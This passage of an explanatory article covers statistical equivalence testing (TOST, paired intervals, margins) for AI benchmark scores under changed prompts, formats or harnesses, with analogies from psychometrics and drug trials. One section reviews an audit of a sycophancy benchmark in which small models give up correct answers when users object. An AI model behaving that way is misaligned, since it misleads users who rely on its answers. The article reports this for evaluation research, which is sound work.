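# Testing whether AI evaluation scores stay equivalent when prompts, tools or interfaces change

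## What it means for two versions of a test to give equivalent scores

Developers and outside evaluators measure what an AI system can do with tests, usually large fixed sets of questions or tasks known as benchmarks. The score depends on both the system and how the test is given, including the wording of the prompt, the required answer format, the available tools and the software between the system and the test. Two versions of a test give equivalent scores when a score from one can stand in for a score from the other. Equivalence matters most when someone compares scores from different sources. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) criticise the habit of comparing scores from different developers' technical reports, because small and often unreported details of the set-up can change both the scores and the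 ranking.

### One item under three conditions

An evaluator can put the same question to a language model in different ways. The question might ask for the average speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours. She can give four lettered options and ask for a letter. She can leave out the options and let the model write its answer freely, in which case a program has to compare the answer with "72 km/h". Or she can put the model in an agent loop with a code interpreter, where it issues commands one at a time, receives the output of each, and finally writes its answer to a file that a checking script opens.

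The arithmetic is the same each time, but each version can go wrong in different ways. With lettered options, a model that cannot do the sum can still guess the right answer one time in four. With an open answer, the checker may reject a correct answer written as "seventy-two kilometres per hour". Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Many different strings express the same answer, and the best automatic tools for recognising that are the models being tested. In the loop, the model can run out of steps or save the file in the wrong folder. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found a fault of this kind, where a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it while the checker looked in only one place.

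Some vocabulary follows from the example. An *item* is one question or task in a test. A *condition* is one complete way of giving the test: prompt, answer form, tools, software, settings and scoring rule. The train problem above appears under three conditions, and a change to the scoring rule alone would make a fourth. The *harness* is the software that presents a test to a model, passes on its actions and records the result. The *scaffold* is the part of the harness that organises the model's work, such as action loops, helper agents, tools and memory. (Usage varies. Anthropic keeps "evaluation harness" for the software that runs and grades the test, and uses "agent harness" as another name for the scaffold.)

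In a *paired comparison*, the same model answers the same items under both conditions, so the evaluator can compare the two results for each item. A *changed item* is one the scorer marks right under one condition and wrong under the other. Differences between percentages are given in *percentage points* (pp), so a drop from 80% to 78% is 2 pp.

### Three things "the scores agree" can mean

Someone who reports that scores agree across two conditions may mean that the average score is the same, that the models come in the same order, or that the models get the same items right. It's easy to slide from one of these claims to another. Here are invented scores for three models on a test of 100 items:

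| Condition | Model P | Model Q | Model R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 60% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Open answer | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Agent loop | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

Switching from lettered options to open answers lowers every model's score by 10 percentage points but doesn't change their ranking. The switch doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best model, but it reverses the answer for someone who wants to know whether Model Q meets a 65% threshold. Switching from lettered options to the agent loop leaves the average at 70%, so the *mean shift* (the average score under one condition minus the average under the other) is zero, but the best model becomes the worst.

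Model Q scores 70% on the 100 items both with lettered options and in the loop. It may have solved the same 70 items both times, or it may have failed 30 items under one condition and a completely different 30 under the other. In the second case, the results changed on 60 items while the score stayed the same. That is harmless if only the total matters, but misleading if anyone uses the results to list which tasks the model can do.

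Agreement on items is the most demanding of these claims, because if each model gets exactly the same items right on both versions, the models' averages and ranking must also stay the same. This only holds if the agreement is perfect. Suppose two models score 80% and 81% on a 100-item test. If one item changes from wrong to right for the first model and one changes from right to wrong for the second, each model's results still match on 99 items, but the ranking reverses.

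Real models' scores can also change substantially while their average and ranking barely move. Biderman and colleagues ran five open models, now several generations old, on ARC, a set of school science questions. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question, and the harness checked which candidate answer the model assigned the highest probability. In the other, the prompt also listed lettered options. Mixtral-8x7B rose from 56.7% to 81.3% with the letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. The average over the five models changed by only about 4 percentage points because the gains and losses largely cancelled. The ranking stayed the same except at the bottom, where Falcon-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B swapped places by a margin well within their error bars.

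### The move from paper to computer

Psychologists faced this problem about forty years ago, when publishers began moving personality inventories and aptitude tests from paper to the screen. An established paper test came with norms, tables that show how a reference group scored. The question was whether a clinician could use the paper test's norms to interpret a score from the computer version. In *Guidelines for Computer Testing*, Green recalls that the American Psychological Association (APA) was getting several calls a week from members with questions or complaints about computerised tests. In 1986 the APA published guidelines that Green had helped to write.

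The APA sets two criteria for equivalence. First, the rank orders of people who take the test in both ways must "closely approximate each other". Second, the means, spreads and shapes of the two score distributions must be approximately the same, if necessary after the publisher has rescaled the computer scores.

The first criterion matters more. Rescaling can correct the scores if only the second fails, but if the first fails, nobody can claim that the two versions measure the same thing, even if their distributions match. In the invented table above, for example, lettered options and the agent loop yield the same three scores, 60%, 70% and 80%, but a model's score can differ between the two. The APA set no criterion for single items, which makes sense for its purpose, since norms apply to total scores. It also gave no figure for how closely the two versions must match.

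Schulenberg and Yutrzenka (1999), in *The equivalence of computerized and paper-and-pencil psychological instruments*, suggest that the literature looks contradictory partly because researchers defined equivalence differently. They care most about whether both versions measure the same trait. In one study they review, 97 students filled in depression and anxiety questionnaires on paper and on a computer. Depression scores rose with students' discomfort around computers, but only in the computer version, so that version was measuring something besides depression. Rescaling the whole group's scores would not remove this effect.

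When ability test scores did shift between versions, the cause could be mundane. Green reports two studies from a US Navy research centre in which people scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on a computerised maths test than on paper, even though scores on the two versions were very highly correlated. The computer did not let people go back to earlier items. When the researchers printed the paper test with one item per sheet and forbade looking back, the difference disappeared, which is strong evidence that it came from being unable to go back.

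Speeded tests fared worse. *The Equivalence of Scores from Automated and Conventional Educational and Psychological Tests* (Mazzeo and Harvey, 1988), a review for the American testing organisation ETS, concluded that computer and paper scores on these tests are unlikely to be comparable. Speeded clerical tests are so easy that the score mostly reflects pace, and pressing a key takes much less time than marking an answer sheet. Greaud and Green (1986), in *Equivalence of conventional and computer presentation of speed tests*, found that people were much faster on the computer, but scores on the two versions still correlated highly except where the computer version had altered the task itself. However, Neuman and Baydoun (1998), in *Computerization of Paper-and-Pencil Tests*, gave ten timed clerical tests to 411 students and found no differences between the versions once the procedures matched.

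Changing a test's format can also change what a blank answer means. The Adjective Check List, a personality test, asks people to tick whichever of 300 adjectives describe them. Green cites a study in which people ticked many more adjectives on a computer than on paper, and most of the extra ones were flattering. On paper, an empty box can mean "this isn't me" or "I didn't read that one", but the computer version required a response to every adjective. Relabelling the keys from "yes" and "no" to "check" and "next item" reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

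Researchers never reached a general conclusion about whether paper and computer versions of tests give equivalent scores. The APA asked for evidence for each test, because some tests showed differences in some situations and others did not.

### When the test-taker is a model

The obvious way to compare two versions of a test is to have the same people take both, half of them in each order. Mazzeo and Harvey advised caution about this design because people learn from the first sitting, and taking version A first may help with version B more than the reverse. A language model carries nothing over between runs, as long as the harness starts each run afresh and nobody trains the model on the items in between. An evaluator can therefore run the two versions in any order and give the model the same item twenty times under each condition. This makes it practical to compare single items, which it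 rarely was with people.

The repetition is also necessary because a model's output varies between runs. If a model solves an item half the time, two runs under the same condition will disagree about that item half the time. At a success rate of three quarters, they will disagree three times out of eight. A count of changed items therefore can't show the effect of a new condition unless we know how many items would have changed without it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test for this purpose, which compares two samples from the same model, so that any difference must be noise.

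Evidence about rank order, the APA's first criterion, is much weaker for AI systems than for people because studies of AI systems have far fewer test-takers. Neuman and Baydoun tested 411 students. NIST, the US government's standards institute, ran 22 models on three benchmarks for its 2026 report on evaluation statistics, which is a lot for this field; the comparison on ARC had five. With only three models, two unrelated conditions would still produce the same order one time in six. Many models are also built by the same developer or from similar data, so 22 models may amount to fewer than 22 independent test-takers. Claims about one particular model can have much stronger support, because the sample is then the test items, which can number in the thousands.

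### Sampling error and confidence intervals

Even a score from thousands of items is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of items that the test's makers could have used. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different score, and this luck of the draw is sampling error. The *standard error* gives its typical size. For items marked simply right or wrong it is

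√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of items right and n the number of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works this out for a model that gets half of 164 items right: 4 pp. A 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors to each side of the score, here from roughly 42% to 58%. If an evaluator repeated the exercise with many fresh draws of items and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the score on the whole pool.

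NIST distinguishes accuracy on one fixed benchmark, which is all some people care about, from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed benchmark, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, so the only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers between runs.

Comparing two conditions requires an interval around the difference between their scores. Suppose a model gets 82 of 164 items right under each condition. If the evaluator treats the results as coming from separate sets of items, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±11 percentage points. A paired comparison gives a narrower interval because items that are hard under one condition tend to be hard under the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. If the model got ten items right only under the first condition and ten only under the second, the paired interval would be about ±5 percentage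 points. It would be narrower still if fewer items changed.

Repeated runs also help, but they only reduce the variation in the model's answers. In an example by Miller where item difficulties are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting four answers per item instead of one halves the variance of the score (the square of the standard error). More answers can never cut the variance by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

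These formulas assume that items are independent, but often they aren't. Reading tests ask several questions about the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller took this into account for DROP, a reading benchmark, the standard error was three times as large. An evaluator who shows a model five paraphrases of each question has the same problem, because the paraphrases are not independent items.

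If the confidence interval for the score difference between two conditions runs from −5 to +5 pp, the difference is not statistically significant, because the interval contains zero. But the interval also contains a loss of 5 pp, which may be more than the user of the score can accept. To conclude that the conditions are equivalent, an evaluator must choose in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, called the *equivalence margin*, and then show that the data rule out anything larger in either direction. The standard way to test this is the *two one-sided tests* (TOST) procedure.

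## Testing for equivalence instead of for a difference

An ordinary significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that the true difference between two conditions is zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis, and call the difference significant, when p falls below 0.05. When p is higher, the true difference could be zero, but it could also be large.

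Suppose a new prompt lowers a model's true accuracy by 5 percentage points, because on average ten items in every hundred change from right to wrong and five change from wrong to right. An evaluator who runs both prompts on 100 items will get a p-value above 0.05 about three times in four. If she concludes from this that the prompts are equivalent, she is wrong, and a smaller test would have made the mistake even more likely. So anyone who wants two conditions to agree has an incentive to run few items. Very large tests have the opposite problem, because even a difference of 0.2 percentage points can be statistically significant.

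Doctors and psychologists have been misreading nonsignificant results as showing no effect for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Statistics notes*, considered this a far greater problem in medicine than significant results with no clinical importance. In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), they cited a trial whose investigators had concluded that removing the adenoids is not effective, although the 95% interval included an 18% absolute reduction in the risk of further ear infections. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding made this mistake.

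### The problem in drug trials

Drug researchers could not avoid the problem, because they often need to show that two products are equivalent. The maker of a generic drug, for example, has to show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes the standard method of the time. Researchers first tested for a difference. If they found none, they estimated the test's *power*, which is its chance of detecting a true difference of a given size. They declared the drugs equivalent if the test had an estimated chance of at least 80% of detecting a difference large enough to matter.

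Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that this "power approach" can penalise good data. In his example, the largest tolerable difference is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The power approach concludes equivalence if the standard error is 6 units but not if it is 2, because a difference of 10 is then significantly different from zero. Yet the more precise study is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

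The power approach also protects unevenly against false claims of equivalence. When the true difference is exactly 20 units, the chance of declaring equivalence anyway can reach 6% in a study of about 12 people and nearly 10% in a larger one. The maximum approaches 20% as sample size increases.

### Two one-sided tests

TOST reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the conditions differ by at least the margin, and the evaluator has to find evidence against that. She proceeds as follows:

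1. She chooses the equivalence margin Δ before she sees the results.
2. She sets up two null hypotheses. One is that the true difference is −Δ or lower, and the other is that it is +Δ or higher.
3. She tests each of them with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, she rejects the first null hypothesis when (d + Δ)/SE is above 1.645, and the second when (d − Δ)/SE is below −1.645.
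4. She concludes that the conditions are equivalent only if she rejects both.

The number 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. Small samples require a slightly larger value, from the t distribution. A test that doesn't reject both null hypotheses hasn't shown equivalence, but it hasn't shown a difference either. Schuirmann notes that a further study of the same products could still establish equivalence.

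The p-value of the equivalence test is the larger of the two one-sided p-values. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) gives an example comparing success rates on the same 40 tasks under two set-ups, with a margin of ±10 pp. Neither of the two versions of the calculation comes close to showing equivalence. In one, the observed difference was −10.00 pp, right at the edge of the margin, so p was exactly 0.5. In the other, the difference was −9.58 pp and p was 0.471.

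The evaluator can also do both tests with a single confidence interval. Rearranging the inequalities in step 3 gives d − 1.645 × SE > −Δ and d + 1.645 × SE < Δ. The left-hand sides are the ends of the 90% confidence interval, so the evaluator can conclude equivalence exactly when the whole interval lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% because each test has a 5% error rate in one tail, and leaving out 5% at each end leaves the middle 90%.

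Running both tests at the 5% level keeps the risk of falsely claiming equivalence at or below 5%. The two risks don't add up to 10% because the true difference can't be below −Δ and above +Δ at the same time. If the conditions are not equivalent, only one of the null hypotheses is true, and the evaluator can claim equivalence only by wrongly rejecting that one. The risk reaches 5% only when the true difference lies exactly at the margin.

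In Schuirmann's example, TOST reverses both conclusions. With a standard error of 6, the 90% interval runs from about −1 to 21 and crosses the margin, so the test does not show equivalence. With a standard error of 2, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 and lies within the margin, so it does.

Drug regulators still rely on the 90% interval. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, cite the rule that the interval for the ratio of the two drugs' averages must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, set out to bring TOST into psychology, where earlier attempts had largely failed. He blamed this partly on a lack of accessible software, and provided a spreadsheet and an R package. According to Tomek and colleagues, psychologists have increasingly adopted the method, but life scientists still underuse it.

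*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* argues for using two one-sided tests (TOST) in language model evaluation. Some interfaces reveal only the probabilities of a model's few most likely next words, and the study tested whether this truncation distorts a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The measure changed by at most 0.00006, far less than the 0.02 margin chosen in advance, so the two conditions were equivalent.

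### The formula for right and wrong answers

Let an evaluator run one model on n items under conditions A and B. Let b be the number of items the model gets right only under A, and c the number it gets right only under B. The difference between the two scores is

(b − c)/n

and the variance of this difference is

((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n.

The formula for the standard error comes from scoring each item +1 if it is right only under A, −1 if only under B, and 0 if the result doesn't change. The mean of these values is (b − c)/n and the mean of their squares is (b + c)/n. The variance of a single value is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Dividing this by n gives the variance of the average, and the standard error is its square root. Items with the same result under both conditions affect the calculation only through n. Medical statisticians count matched pairs of patients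 in the same way, as in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching*.

In a test with n = 1,000, b = 40 and c = 30, the difference is 1.0 pp in favour of A. The variance is (0.07 − 0.0001)/1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.84 pp. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, from about −0.4 to 2.4 pp. With an equivalence margin of 2 pp, the evaluator can't conclude that the conditions are equivalent, because the interval extends past 2 pp. She can't conclude that they differ either, because zero lies well inside the interval.

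With four times as many items in the same proportions, n = 4,000, b = 160 and c = 120. The difference is still 1.0 pp, but the standard error halves to 0.42 pp and the 90% interval shrinks to about 0.3 to 1.7 pp. This interval lies inside the margin, so the conditions are equivalent. The 95% interval, about 0.2 to 1.8 pp, excludes zero, so the difference is also statistically significant.

Ignoring the pairing would widen the 90% interval. In the smaller test, it would run from about −2.0 to 4.0 pp if the scores were 80% and 79%. In the simulations in *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses*, paired methods for yes-or-no outcomes also had error rates closer to their stated rates than unpaired methods did.

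The formula is unreliable when results change on very few items. If a model gives the same results on all 50 items of a small test, b and c are both zero and the interval has zero width, as if the conditions were certain to be identical. Even if results change between the conditions on about 6% of all such items, a sample of 50 will include none of those items about one time in twenty.

### Four possible verdicts

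An evaluator who runs both a test for a difference and a test for equivalence can reach four verdicts. In each case in the table below, the margin is 2 percentage points and 7% of items change. The equivalence test uses the 90% interval, and the test for a difference uses the 95% interval.

| Items | Right only under A | Right only under B | Difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
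| 4,000 | 142 | 138 | 0.1 pp | −0.6 to 0.8 | −0.7 to 0.9 | Equivalent, no significant difference |
| 4,000 | 160 | 120 | 1.0 pp | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Equivalent and significantly different |
| 4,000 | 200 | 80 | 3.0 pp | 2.3 to 3.7 | 2.2 to 3.8 | Significantly different, equivalence not shown |
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 1.0 pp | −0.4 to 2.4 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Undetermined |

The second verdict means that a real difference exists but is too small to matter. The third covers two situations that an evaluator should distinguish. In the table, the whole interval lies above 2 pp, so the difference exceeds the margin. If the interval had run from 0.8 to 2.2 pp, the difference would still be significant, but it might lie on either side of the margin. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* reports a case of the second situation. It compared three pairs of conditions on GPQA Diamond, a science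 benchmark. With 198 items, none of the comparisons could settle whether the conditions were equivalent, but the interval excluded zero in the one that changed the randomness setting of the model's answers.

Some researchers merge the verdicts into three. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), a comparison of programs that label emotions in text, records a pair as equivalent if the 90% interval lies within the margin. Otherwise, it records a difference if p is below 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons, and calls the remaining pairs inconclusive. Under this rule, the second row of the table would count simply as equivalent. That is reasonable as long as the reader also sees the interval, which shows that A is slightly better.

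The same study reports the smallest margin at which each pair would have passed, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. In the worked example, it is 2.4 pp with 1,000 items and 1.7 pp with 4,000. Readers who use other margins can then draw their own conclusions. However, adopting this figure as the margin afterwards would be a mistake, since every data set passes at some margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore calls such figures "exclusion bounds", meaning that they show which differences the data rule out without implying that smaller ones are negligible. One of its comparisons has a bound of ±0.427 standard deviations, and the study treats the result as inconclusive because no defensible margin would be that wide.

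A finding of equivalence is also valid only if the change reached the model. If a bug made the harness send the old prompt under both conditions, the scores would be similar and the equivalence test would succeed. Lakens sees an inherent asymmetry here between showing an effect and showing that no worthwhile effect exists. The statistics can't detect this failure, so the evaluator has to inspect the transcripts or check some other sign that the conditions differed.

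### Bootstrap intervals, related items and repeated runs

The *bootstrap* gives a confidence interval without a formula for the variance. A program draws n items at random from the n items in the test, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. It keeps each item's results under A and B together and calculates the difference for the new set. It repeats this, say, 10,000 times, sorts the differences, and cuts off the lowest and highest 5%. The remaining differences span a 90% interval, which the evaluator compares with the margin as before.

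For a difference in the share of correct answers, the bootstrap and the formula give almost the same interval when n is large. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in such cases, but accepts it for complicated sampling schemes or quantities that are not simple averages. The bootstrap doesn't help when no item's result changed, because every resample then gives a difference of zero.

It also doesn't help with related items unless the program takes the relation into account. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* draws whole groups of identical texts for this reason. Miller gives a formula that accounts for related items in a paired comparison. The evaluator takes each item's difference between A and B, subtracts the average difference, and adds up the results within each group. She then squares the group totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by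 n. When items in a group tend to change in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring and the standard error grows.

This effect can change the conclusion of an equivalence test. Suppose that the 4,000 items in the worked example are 1,000 questions, each in four languages, and that the four versions of a question always change together. The standard error then returns to 0.84 pp and the interval to −0.4 to 2.4 pp, the same as with 1,000 items, and the result no longer supports equivalence. Real benchmarks usually fall somewhere in between. On MGSM, which consists of grade-school maths questions translated into several languages, Miller found that grouping raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 pp. On RACE-H, a reading test, the standard error rose by only about a tenth. An interval that is too narrow can lead to a false finding of a difference in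 a test for a difference, and to a false finding of equivalence in an equivalence test.

When a model answers the same item 20 times, those answers don't count as 20 items, so Miller advises averaging the answers for each item first. If a model gets an item right 14 times out of 20 under A and 11 times under B, the item contributes a difference of 0.15. The formula with b and c no longer applies, because the differences are now fractions, but the standard error is still the standard deviation of the item differences divided by the square root of n.

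*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows what can go wrong when an evaluator doesn't match results by item. It tested whether two conditions were equivalent within 5 percentage points, using the average scores from three runs, and both one-sided tests succeeded. But three averages provide little information about how much the result depends on the choice of items. If the stored results had been linked across conditions, a paired test on the 5,000 items would have required no further model calls. The paper therefore treats its claim of equivalence as only suggestive.

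### Non-inferiority tests

Sometimes an evaluator needs to rule out a difference in only one direction. If she replaces an expensive harness with a cheap one, for example, she may worry only that the cheap one will make models look less capable than they are. She can then use a *non-inferiority test*, which keeps only one of the two one-sided tests, the one that can rule out the new condition being worse by the margin or more.

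Suppose A is the new condition in the worked example with 1,000 items. The 90% interval for A's advantage over B runs from −0.4 to 2.4 pp. A may therefore be worse by about 0.4 pp, which is within the 2 pp margin, so the non-inferiority test succeeds even though TOST failed. If B is the new condition, the test fails because B may be worse by 2.4 pp.

After showing that a new treatment is non-inferior, medical researchers sometimes test whether it is better. *A randomized, controlled noninferiority study of adjustable compression wraps* compared the 95% interval with a threshold fixed in advance, which is stricter than using the 90% interval. Only if the wraps proved non-inferior to bandages did the study plan to test whether they reduced leg swelling by at least 50 millilitres more.

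Passing a non-inferiority test does not make scores interchangeable. A new harness that raised every model's score by 10 percentage points would easily pass, but its scores would not be comparable with those from the old one.

### Bayes factors

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. BF₀₁ is the probability of the data if the true difference is zero, divided by their probability under an alternative in which it is not zero. A value of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is no difference as they are under the alternative. Many researchers treat values between one third and 3 as inconclusive. Unlike an ordinary p-value, a Bayes factor can support the hypothesis that there is no difference.

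The difficulty is that the analyst has to specify the alternative, including how large a difference to expect if there is one. In the test with 4,000 items and a difference of 1.0 pp, suppose the alternative is a normal distribution of possible differences centred on zero. If its standard deviation is 2 pp, the data favour a difference by about 3 to 1. If it is 10 pp, the same data slightly favour zero, by about 1.4 to 1, because the wider distribution gives less probability to small differences.

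This kind of Bayes factor also doesn't involve a margin, so it can favour a real difference even when the data show equivalence. A difference of 1 pp, for example, can be both real and tolerable. TOST is usually more useful for comparing test conditions, since hardly anyone needs two prompts to have exactly the same effect. Lakens regards Bayesian and conventional tests as answers to complementary questions and suggests reporting both.

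### One confirmed null in an audit of a sycophancy benchmark

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, use both methods to audit SycEval, a benchmark that measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user disputes its answer. In one part of the audit, they moved the instruction on how to format the reply from the user's objection to the original question and measured the change in how often small open models gave in. They collected 20 answers per item and condition, compared the conditions item by item, and set an equivalence margin of ±4.5 percentage points in advance.

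| Model and answer form | Items | Change | p for a difference | Equivalence within ±4.5 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | 196 | +0.7 pp | 0.49 | Shown (p = 0.0415) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free answers | 191 | −5.1 pp | 0.0025 | No test reported |
| Qwen3-4B, lettered options | 36 | −7.8 pp | 0.10 or 0.017 | Not shown |
| Qwen2.5-3B, lettered options | 36 | +19.0 pp | 0.046 | Not shown |
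| Llama-3.1-8B, lettered options | 38 | −7.0 pp | 0.17 | No test reported |

Only the first contrast is a confirmed null, and its Bayes factor of 11.89 also favours no difference. However, it passed the equivalence test only narrowly. Its p-value of 0.0415 implies a 90% interval from roughly −2.9 to 4.3 pp, so with a margin of 4 pp this contrast would have been undetermined too.

Moving the instruction changed Qwen3-4B's free-form replies, which grew from 276 to 797 characters. The overall rate at which the model gave in combines cases where the user was wrong with cases where the user was right. After the move, the model abandoned correct answers less often, in 28.8% of cases instead of 32.8%, but it accepted more corrections, so the overall rate stayed level. The equivalence test covers only the combined rate and does not show whether either part stayed equivalent.

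Gupta and colleagues describe the result for Qwen3-4B with lettered options as unresolved. They give two different p-values, so it isn't clear whether the difference is significant. When they reran the model at full numerical precision instead of in compressed form, the change was −11.1 pp with p = 0.0455, which makes a real effect more likely. For Qwen2.5-3B, they write that TOST "rejects equivalence", but TOST can only show equivalence or fail to show it. The estimated change for this model is large but depends on which items are counted. On all 42 items it had answered correctly, rather than the 36 it shared with Qwen3-4B, the change was +14.3 pp and no longer significant.

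The study's main claim rests on a direct test of whether the two Qwen models responded differently to the move. Their responses differed by 26.8 percentage points (p = 0.0059), although this difference isn't significant after correction for all 41 contrasts in that analysis. The direct test is necessary because a significant result for one model but not another doesn't show that the models differ.

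The audit is less consistent about its margins. For the unresolved Qwen3-4B contrast, it gives a bound of ±15.2 pp instead of ±4.5 and attributes the wider bound to having fewer items. Two further contrasts test whether it matters if the objection names an answer. Their bounds are ±11.4 and ±9.0 pp on 39 and 28 items, with Bayes factors of 2.64 and 3.95. A bound that widens as the sample shrinks reflects the experiment's precision, so it can't serve as an equivalence margin, which has to be based on how large a difference the score's users can tolerate.

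## How large a difference to tolerate, and how many items that takes

Evaluators can justify an equivalence margin on four main grounds: the difference that would change a decision, the gap between the compared models, the variation in scores when the same test is repeated, and the margin other researchers usually use. These can give very different margins for the same test. A margin of 2 percentage points may be too wide for a model that scores 98% and needlessly strict for one that scores 50%.

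### The smallest difference that would change a decision

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a study of how to check language models' simulations of human behaviour, sets the margin by how the result will be used. Medical researchers have long done this with the "minimal clinically important difference", the smallest change in a score that matters to a patient. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement equivalence and feasibility of the EORTC QLQ-PR25*, compared paper and touch-screen versions of a questionnaire for prostate cancer patients. They set the margin at ±5 points on a 100-point scale, the minimal important difference reported in earlier studies. Ninety-nine patients completed both versions, and four of the five scales passed the equivalence test.

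Suppose a company will let a model sort insurance claims without human review only if it gets at least 95% of them right. A score 2 pp lower on the new harness doesn't change the decision if the model scored 98% on the old one, but reverses it if the model scored 96%. If the model scored exactly 95%, any drop reverses the decision, so no margin is small enough to rule that out. The company therefore has to decide how wide a band of scores around 95% to treat as inconclusive, and it can set the margin at half the width of that band.

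If no threshold has been set, the harm errors cause can guide how large a difference to tolerate. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the errors from 20 to 40 per 1,000 items, while a fall from 50% to 48% raises them from 500 to 520. If each error does the same harm, the two falls are equally bad. But if people have to find and repair the errors, the first fall may double their workload while they barely notice the second.

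In that case, the evaluator could set a margin on the ratio of the error rates. The limits that drug regulators use, 0.80 and 1.25, would allow a 2% error rate to become anything from 1.6% to 2.5%. But they would also allow a 50% error rate to become anything from 40% to 62.5%, which hardly anyone would accept as equivalent. A ratio therefore works well when errors are rare, but a margin in percentage points works better in the middle of the scale.

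### The gap between the models

If the purpose is to rank models, the margin has to be at most half the gap between them, because one model's score could fall by nearly the full margin while the other's rises by nearly as much. If Model P leads Model Q by 3 pp under the old condition, a margin of at most 1.5 pp is needed to guarantee that P still leads under the new one. When the leading models all score at least 98%, they lie within 2 pp of each other, so a 2 pp margin can't guarantee any ranking among them. The same margin is safe when models score around 50% and lie 10 pp apart.

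The same reasoning applies when a test has to detect the effect of a change such as a new training method. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* compares an intervention's effect on real people with its effect in a simulation. If the real effect is well inside the margin, a simulation that doesn't respond to the intervention at all can pass the equivalence test. Similarly, equivalence within ±5 pp doesn't show that a new harness still detects a 3 pp improvement.

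Basing the margin on the gaps between models' scores is difficult in practice because those gaps change whenever someone releases a new model. Two models may also have the same true score, which would require a margin of zero. It is more workable to choose the smallest gap worth reporting as a real difference and derive the margin from that.

### The health questionnaire that researchers gave twice

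The EQ-5D-5L is a short health questionnaire that researchers often use in clinical trials. People rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety on five-level scales, and a formula turns the answers into an index on which 1 means full health. They also rate their overall health from 0 to 100. In *Agreement Among Paper and Electronic Modes of the EQ-5D-5L*, Lundy, Coons and colleagues (2020) tested whether web, tablet, handheld and automated phone versions give the same results as paper.

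They followed a task force recommendation that an electronic version should not have to meet a higher standard than the paper original. To measure how consistent answers on paper were, they gave the paper form to 60 people twice, with half an hour of puzzles, reading or television in between. Some answers changed, and one participant moved from one end of the self-care scale to the other. On average, the index fell by 0.003 and the health rating rose by 0.8 points.

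The researchers then calculated the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely each person's two scores agree and equals 1 if they agree perfectly. It was 0.946 for the index and 0.964 for the health rating, and the lower limits of the 95% intervals were 0.911 and 0.940. They used these limits as thresholds, so the interval for an electronic version had to lie entirely above the limit for that measure. For differences in average scores, they set margins of ±0.040 on the index and ±4.0 on the health rating.

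Four new groups of 60 or 61 people each completed three versions in varying order. This gave 12 comparisons between versions, or 24 counting both scores, and all 24 met both criteria. The result closest to failing was the agreement between paper and the handheld device on the index, where the interval started at 0.921. Another group's health ratings were 0.8 points lower on the handheld device than on paper. This difference was statistically significant, but its interval of 0.1 to 1.5 points was well within the margin.

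Only the thresholds for agreement came from the repeated paper sessions, though. For the averages, Lundy and colleagues took the standard deviation of the paper scores, about 0.16 on the index and 16 points on the health rating, and made the full tolerated range half that wide, which gives ±0.04 and ±4. But this standard deviation describes how much health differs between people, and it would be about the same if everyone had given identical answers both times. The average changes between the two paper sessions were much smaller, with 95% intervals of −0.011 to 0.017 and −1.9 to 0.3. Most of the 24 comparisons would have passed even with margins of 0.017 and 1.9, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this choice.

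Lundy and colleagues suspect that people remembered some of their answers after half an hour, which would have made the versions agree more closely. They advise other researchers not to reuse their thresholds.

### Repeated model runs as the standard

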